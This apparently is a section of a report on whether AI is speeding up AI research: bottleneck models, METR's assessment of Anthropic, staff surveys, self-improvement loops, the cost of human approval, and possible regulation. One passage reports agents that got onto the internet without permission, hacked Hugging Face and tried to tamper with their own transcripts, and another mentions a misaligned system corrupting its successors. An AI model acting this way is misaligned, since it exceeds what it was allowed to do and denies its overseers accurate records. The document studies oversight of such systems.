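Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because better software gets more out of that power. If each accounts for half of the improvement and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software accounts for two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

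Software progress needs experiments as well as labor. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally and software progress rises with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labor has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates the present gain in labor at about ten times, meaning that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one. This is worth more than hiring ten times as many people, because a larger team loses time to coordination.

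The same steps give the fastest progress the bottleneck model allows at each level of automation. The table assumes unlimited AI labor, equal weights throughout, and ideas that are no harder to find than before. σ measures how easily automated tasks make up for human ones.

| Automated share | Labor gain, σ = 0 | Overall progress, σ = 0 | Labor gain, σ = 0.5 | Overall progress, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
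| 25 percent | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 75 percent | 4 | 1.5 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 90 percent | 10 | 2.1 | 100 | 5.5 |
| 99 percent | 100 | 5.5 | 10,000 | 50 |

If σ is 0, a company that automates half of its research makes progress only a fifth faster, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Doubling the pace takes about 90 percent automation if σ is 0 and about 67 percent if it is 0.5.

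### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny describes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

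METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

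The result depends on how METR analyzes the scores. Other reasonable choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's models are also close to the top score on many of the tests, which makes further gains harder to measure.

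The answer also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. Including the internal models rules out that explanation. Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup had been about 1.7 times before METR included the latest internal models.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict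 reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

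### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the speed-up began. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right, AI helped to double the pace while people were still involved in all the most important work.

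That is more than we would expect from the table. If people still do 44 percent of Anthropic's research, which was the middle guess in the previous section, progress could be at most about 1.25 times as fast with a σ of 0 and 1.6 times as fast with a σ of 0.5. Either people do less of the research than that, or AI substitutes for human work more easily than these values of σ imply, or AI caused less of the speed-up than METR thinks.

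Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the last of these. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and the extra experiments cause part of the speed-up. Tadepalli illustrates this with a model in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. The paper puts AI's part of the acceleration below 50 percent. For example, if labor and research compute had both grown by the same factor, labor would account for 55 percent of the extra software progress. Multiplying that share by METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent for AI.

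METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use computing power that doesn't go toward training the final model. But the two estimates measure partly different things. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI still caused the whole speed-up, though it could not have done so with a fixed number of chips.

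Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the pace of AI progress roughly doubled even though only the growth of labor sped up, not the growth of computing power. This would rule out the strongest views of compute as a bottleneck. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and experimental compute is 0.5, unlimited labor can at most double the pace of software progress, and doubling the pace of overall progress would require a larger software speed-up. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers' models, and AI caused 80 percent of the gain, software progress need only be about 1.6 times as fast, which a σ of 0.5 allows. Davidson's argument also fails if Tadepalli is right that the growth of research compute sped up too.

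To Davidson, METR's findings show most clearly that a modest rise in capability brought a large rise in useful research labor. Davidson treats them as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterward. Even on this reading, a shortage of chips could limit progress later.

### A different result from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

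The bottleneck argument predicts this for a company at that stage. If people still take part in seven of every eight changes, AI can write most of the code without removing much of the waiting and checking. But steering a change may take a minute or a day, so the 88 percent doesn't measure how much of the work people do.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more positive in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. In that loose sense, his statement is compatible with the October report, because AI can help a great deal while the index climbs at its old rate. Faster releases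 don't show that progress has sped up, since a company can release models more often with smaller improvements in each.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have sped up by different amounts, but they also used different indexes and baselines, and only Anthropic's result includes an outside evaluator's judgment. METR's range goes as low as 1.1 times under some choices, so the two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest.

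### What time horizons show

METR's time horizons cover models from all developers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Public models now complete half of the new, harder tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

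Steady exponential growth has a constant doubling time, however steep the curve looks, so an acceleration would show up as a shorter doubling time. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on. The trend therefore sped up around 2024, well before AI led any noticeable share of the research, and has changed little since.

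If Anthropic's doubled pace since October 2025 had carried over fully to time horizons, those horizons would now be doubling about every two months. The published trend might not show this because it is fitted to two years of models, which hides a change in the last few months, and because it includes slower companies and leaves out the strongest internal models.

Time horizons also mainly measure the work that AI is best at. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction. In METR's November update, models fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. Time horizons could keep doubling on schedule while AI's judgment improved much more slowly, and judgment is a large part of the work people still do.

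### What staff say about their own speed-up

AI companies often ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. At Anthropic, the reported gains have risen steeply. A post by wunan discussing an early-2026 system card (the document a company publishes about a new model) mentions a median gain of two times among heavy users. Staff reported gains of about four times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by November they were informally reporting about 12 times. In a METR survey, technical workers more generally reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

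Developers can misjudge whether AI speeds up their work. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they believed it had saved 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

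That result is now out of date because the tools have improved a lot. By February 2026, METR (2026) had newer data on developers and thought AI was probably speeding them up more than in the trial. But many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, and leaving those tasks out removes the cases where AI helps most. The trial still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, not only about the size of the effect.

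Company surveys have further problems. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, citing its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the question and how long people had spent answering it. Someone who says "four times" may mean that they write code four times faster, finish four times as many tasks, or think the whole company would need four times the staff without AI. Those claims imply very different speed-ups in research.

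The trend would still be informative if the bias were consistent, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the upward trend clear even though the sizes are hard to interpret. The 12-fold figure is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but it only weakly confirms that estimate, which could easily be off by a large factor in either direction, and the staff reports are informal.

### Measuring the strength of the loop

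Progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner without more people or chips. A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that this will happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, shows how to calculate whether it does.

They describe AI development as a set of links, such as those from better algorithms to more capable models and from more capable models to faster research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage rise in the output when the input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the loop's strength. For example, if 1 percent better algorithms made models 0.5 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capable models made algorithms improve 0.8 percent faster, the loop's strength would be 0.4.

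Finding better algorithms also directly affects the search for more, mostly by using up the easy ideas. Cunningham and colleagues add this effect to the loop through AI capabilities. If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows down unless people or chips are added.

To compare this condition with data, they rearrange it into a product of three numbers that must exceed 1:

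- Returns to research, which they take to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- The gain in capability from better algorithms. They assume it equals the gain from more training compute, which is about 6.5 ECI points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 4.5 points per doubling.
- The gain in research productivity from each extra ECI point, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

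With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the third must be at least 1/6.5, which gives the threshold of about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet it, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models that are further apart. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as staff reported, it rose about 9 percent per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the average gain per point is probably lower.

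Whether AI progress is now accelerating depends on the latest data points rather than the average since 2025. The gain from each new model has probably been rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a test by Favaro and Clark, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

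The staff reports allow a rough update. Suppose they were right in April and November, so that AI's boost to labor tripled, and the models gained ten points in between. Labor would then have become about 12 percent more productive per point. Research also needs experiments, so if labor and experiments have equal weight, research output would have risen only about 6 percent per point. For output to have risen 15 percent per point, the boost to labor would have had to triple over a gain of fewer than four points.

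All of these numbers depend on uncertain assumptions. In a note on the paper, METR researchers called its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. If returns to research were 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 10 percent. The 6.5 also assumes that better algorithms and more training compute are interchangeable, but there is evidence that some improvements work mainly in very large training runs. On a fixed stock of chips, such improvements would eventually stop producing gains.

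A total above 1 might also last only briefly. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use one unit of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's use to a tenth cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, an efficiency gain of about 80 percent. Reducing it to a tenth again cuts the total to 1.01, a gain of only 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Anthropic's past year could be the start of a lasting acceleration or of a spurt, and the pace so far would look the same in either case.

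### Naam's case for diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar calculation. He argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, and as ideas get harder to find, they may need better AI to avoid slowing down. Naam therefore expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, but no sudden explosion.

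By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger (15 divided by 9). Much of the difference depends on how much one trusts the fourfold productivity gain. In their formula, a gap of five to ten times would mean research productivity had risen by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 over the same 16 points. That is plausible for mid-2026 if staff greatly overestimated their own speed-up.

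Naam's claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration is harder to defend now. METR's assessment came out less than six weeks later and included internal models that outsiders could not see. Naam could answer that the assessment relied on test scores, and that time horizons inside companies have been far shorter than tests suggest. But if Cotra is right that labor is ten times as productive, research output has roughly tripled, which is well above what a gap of five to ten implies for those 16 points. Tripling over 16 points is still only about 7 percent per point, and Anthropic's newest models have gained more than 16 points, so the loop would still fall short on average.

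The rising cost of AI progress shows that ideas are getting harder to find, but not whether AI labor will grow faster than that difficulty. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, efficiency triples only because research inputs triple, yet the self-improvement loop can still sustain itself if better AI supplies enough of those inputs.

Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and asks for better data. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic and notes that its argument rests on many assumptions. Smith also doubts that the answer matters much in practice, since AI may soon surpass people at most things without an intelligence explosion.

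### Observations that would separate the four views

A single doubling of the pace fits all four views of the bottleneck argument. They differ about what should happen next.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation is the turning point | Moderate gains now, then a sharp rise in projects that no longer wait for people | Projects that run without people progress little faster than those with a few human approvals |
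| Remaining human tasks keep progress slow | The speed-up levels off while people keep a sizable share of the work | The pace keeps rising although people still make the main decisions |
| Fast partial automation is enough | The pace rises year after year, and each ECI point adds more than about 15 percent to research productivity | The speed-up levels off although the human share keeps shrinking |
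| Other limits take over | Extra AI labor helps less and less unless experimental compute grows too | The pace keeps rising while research compute grows no faster than before |

The most useful number to track over the next year is the change in the speed-up. If Anthropic's pace stayed at about twice the old one, that would be evidence of some kind of limit. If it rose to four times the old pace while people still supervised the work, it would be much more likely that partial automation is enough for fast progress. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within the next year, though the details are redacted.

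A leveling-off would not show whether people or chips were the limit. Companies could find out by giving some teams more AI labor and others more computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, chips are the limit. The answers would still be guesses, like staff estimates of their own speed-up.

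Company revenue is a poor substitute for these measurements. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, and Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year all along. Combined growth can speed up this way even if no company grows faster than before. The same could happen to a capability index that tracks whichever company is ahead.

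## How much warning the last steps give, and whether to keep people in them

When AI becomes more dangerous, people need time to notice, agree on a response and carry it out. If research speeds up mostly in the last few percent of automation, they may have very little time, because progress can look manageable until shortly before it becomes unmanageable.

### From 90 to 99 percent

If nothing can replace missing human work, each halving of the human share doubles the ceiling on research. How suddenly the ceiling rises depends on how that share shrinks. The table compares a laboratory that automates one more percentage point of its work each month with one that halves its human share every six months. The figures for overall progress use Cotra's simple model.

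| Automated share | Ceiling on research | Overall AI progress at the ceiling | Time since 90 percent, at one point a month | Time since 90 percent, halving every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 times | 2.1 times | – | – |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 2.7 times | 5 months | 6 months |
| 98 percent | 50 times | 4.0 times | 8 months | 14 months |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 5.5 times | 9 months | 20 months |

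The first laboratory takes seven and a half years to go from nothing to 90 percent automated, and its ceiling rises tenfold in that time. The ceiling rises tenfold again in the next nine months. A chart of the automated share would be a straight line throughout, so it wouldn't show that the ceiling was rising faster. In the second laboratory, the ceiling doubles every six months from the beginning, and anyone who tracked the human share could predict each doubling.

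Tadepalli's figures on task length fit the second pattern, but at a faster rate. At the central values, the human share halves about every 100 days, so going from 90 to 99 percent automation would take 11 months. At the rate Jones and Tonetti found for American business, the same step would take more than a century.

Even the milder rise in overall progress would strain safety work. If testing a new model takes three months, the test would span about six months of progress at the old pace with 90 percent automation, and more than 16 months with 99 percent. Some defenses also can't speed up as much as AI progress does. Chan and colleagues note that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In cybersecurity, attack and defense are both largely digital, so they could keep pace with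 each other.

### Sudden or gradual

According to Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a self-described rough note, the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anywhere from months to decades. In the note, the shift starts when 1 percent more AI labor would speed up progress a tenth as much as 1 percent more people would, and ends when it would speed up progress nine tenths as much.

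Forethought gives two reasons to expect a gradual shift. One is delay, which ranges from the months it takes to train a leading model to the years it takes to build a chip factory. The other is that AI takes over tasks a few at a time, and more slowly where the tasks are varied, physical or poorly documented. Both reasons apply least to software, so Forethought expects the most sudden shift there. Rapid progress in software could then make the later shifts in chip design and production sudden too.

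By this measure, the shift could begin very late. Suppose AI labor is 1,000 times human labor and σ is 0.5. By Tadepalli's formula, the shift starts at about 91 percent automation and ends at about 97. If the human share halves every six months, the shift takes nine months, enough time to train only three leading models one after another. Before the shift, adding AI workers would help so little that a company might reasonably conclude that progress depended on its people.

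### Who would notice

The tasks that matter most in the last stage of automation also have the least data. A CSET report, which draws on a closed workshop in July 2025, arranges AI research on a ladder from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to reach the top, but evidence of progress there may not appear until shortly before it does. As a partial substitute, CSET suggests measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower steps.

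The workshop's experts disagreed about where this leads. CSET describes four possibilities: a feedback loop that keeps speeding up progress, a similar loop that fizzles out, progress that waits for a few tasks AI can't do, and progress that keeps creating new tasks for people. New data may not settle the disagreement, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, and someone who expects fast progress could answer that better software tools will soon fix that. The experts still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that preparations should start now.

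People outside the companies would probably notice the change later than those inside, because researchers often use new models before the public can. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that AI companies have good reason to automate their own research before other work, so the change would be more abrupt for a teacher or novelist than for an AI researcher. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments could fail to recognize new threats and miss the chance to prepare defenses or coordinate internationally.

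### Anthropic's threshold

A company can try to get an earlier warning by deciding in advance what would count as one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline pace, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in a securities filing on November 10. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

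The policy accepts expectations as well as observations, which helps because the evidence arrives late. In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened. Suppose a company needs six months of results to establish that progress is faster, and the share of its work done by humans halves every six months. If it crosses the threshold at 90 percent automation, it finds out at 95 percent, when the ceiling on its speedup has already doubled.

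But outsiders can't easily check a decision based on forecasts. According to Zinner, the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size and date of the expected acceleration.

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from both staff and AI systems, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its risk reports to outside review. None of these plans limits the speed of research. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), the company said in its November 2 filing that it had no plan for safely letting Claude build its successors autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to preserve human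 control.

### The price of human approval

Waiting for human approval holds up more research as the rest of the work speeds up. If machines work 10 times as fast as people, an hour of waiting for a reviewer means losing 10 hours of research at the old pace. At 1,000 times human speed, the same wait means losing 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

A developer might automate everything except approval, which takes 1 percent of the time people once needed for all the work. The table shows how much faster the developer could then do research than with people alone, assuming nothing else limits the pace.

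| Machine speed | Speed-up with approval | Speed-up without approval | Time a rival without approval needs to match the developer's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 10 | 11 months |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 91 | 1,000 | 33 days |

Dropping the approvals makes research only 9 percent faster at a machine speed of 10, a small gain for the risk, but 11 times faster at 1,000. If nothing may proceed without an approval, σ is 0 for that step, so more AI labor can't make up for a missing one.

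The 1 percent rule limits speed only loosely, though, because the developer can still do up to 100 years' worth of its old research in a year. If human work were the only limit, people would have to keep 10 percent of the work to hold research to 10 times the old pace, and half to hold it to twice the old pace. The case for keeping 1 percent therefore depends mainly on the mistakes that people catch.

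Human approval also delays research less when something else is already slowing it down, so anyone who expects a chip shortage to hold research back should expect approval to add fairly little delay. A developer could also get more projects approved at once by hiring more reviewers, if it could find enough people who understood the work.

### What people can catch

One percent of the original working time leaves reviewers 36 seconds for each hour of research. Nobody can judge an experiment that quickly, so approval would mean little if reviewers spread their time evenly over all the work. If they examined one piece of work in fifty, they would have half an hour for each hour of research they examined, but 98 percent of the work would go unreviewed.

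Faster research also produces more mistakes. Suppose AI makes as many serious errors as people did for the same amount of work, and reviewers catch 90 percent of them. If research runs 50 times as fast, five times as many errors get through each month as the old laboratory made in total. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* argues that automated research carries risks of its own, partly because of the volume of work people would have to supervise.

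Reviewers may also become less capable. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in research could lose both the expertise and the opportunities to recognize problems. They describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. A reviewer who relied on altered transcripts could have approved the work.

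A missed fault could also spread to later AI systems. AISI notes that each generation shapes the next more as AI systems do more of the work. Chan and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a misaligned system deliberately corrupts the development of its successors.

A developer could test whether its approvals are more than a formality by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewers find. It could also put the approvals where they cause the least delay. A week's review before a three-month training run lengthens the cycle by only about 8 percent, and it comes when a mistake is expensive. If training runs shrink to a week, the same review doubles the cycle, and the developer will be more tempted to drop it.

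### Rivals and the cost of delay

A developer that keeps human approvals may lose its lead. Suppose it is ahead of a rival that has dropped them, and the lead equals one year of research at the old pace. The rival catches up in a little over 14 months at a machine speed of 10, and in about a week at 100. CSET expects competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) noted in July that no leading AI company had slowed development on its own in response to warnings about risk.

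Anthropic's statements show the same conflict. In June, the company wanted AI laboratories, including its own, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's October filing as a plan to close the self-improvement loop and a claim that the company would lose to its rivals if it didn't. By this reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

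The one-week figure assumes that the rival has equally good AI and enough chips to use it. A rival that lacked either would need longer. A leading developer therefore has more room to keep its approvals than the competitive argument implies, at least while its machines are not much faster than people.

Delay has drawbacks even without rivals. An essay on Noahpinion lists new cures and abundant robotic labor among the benefits that slower AI progress could postpone. But if people keep 1 percent of the research work, for approval, and machines do the rest 100 times as fast, research still runs about 50 times as fast as before. Medicines need trials and factories, which faster AI research may not speed up much, so halving the pace of AI research at that point would probably slow the arrival of new medicines by much less than half. The essay favors building the option to slow down, and argues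 that with good preparation AI could still advance faster than it does today.

### What governments could require

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that self-improving AI needs a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what kind. Chan and colleagues would start with information, because existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI used inside companies for research or don't specify what to measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report:

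- how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers, and how far each possible bottleneck limits progress
- how much of the research AI does, and how fast AI is improving
- how they decide to widen the internal use of AI, how they supervise it in important decisions, and what incidents have occurred

Reports would have to be frequent. If the human share halves every 100 days, the ceiling on research rises more than twelvefold between one annual report and the next, but by less than a quarter between monthly reports.

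Chan and colleagues also propose that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before companies use new systems internally, or placing outside auditors inside some companies, much as US nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. To control the pace, governments could limit how much capabilities increase in a given period, or prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centers. Tadepalli's analysis suggests limiting efficiency before limiting capability. Governments would need to have all of this ready in advance, since normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion began. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except one they favor.

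Strict reporting rules could also reduce what governments learn. CSET warns that companies that now share information informally might let their lawyers decide what to disclose, and that a fixed list of indicators could become outdated. It suggests giving detailed information to the government and a more general version to the public. It also favors protecting employees who report dangerous but legal activity, because most whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct.

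The UK has so far chosen a voluntary approach. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that several methods of overseeing AI have fallen behind AI progress, especially now that risks appear during development. It wants to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, rather than impose requirements. In its November primer, AISI warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards, which would leave less time to turn best practice into standards.

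Huxiu proposes much stricter rules, with five levels of control that depend on how much of the research loop AI runs. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra restrictions, AI that does most of the research would need a special license and continuous audits, and unsupervised development of fully self-improving AI would in principle be illegal. People would have to approve every major change, which would hold the work back more as machines get faster. The rules would also bar any single system from controlling the whole loop, so that the AI that designs a change doesn't also judge it. That separation could continue at machine speed, but it would offer little protection if both systems had the same fault.
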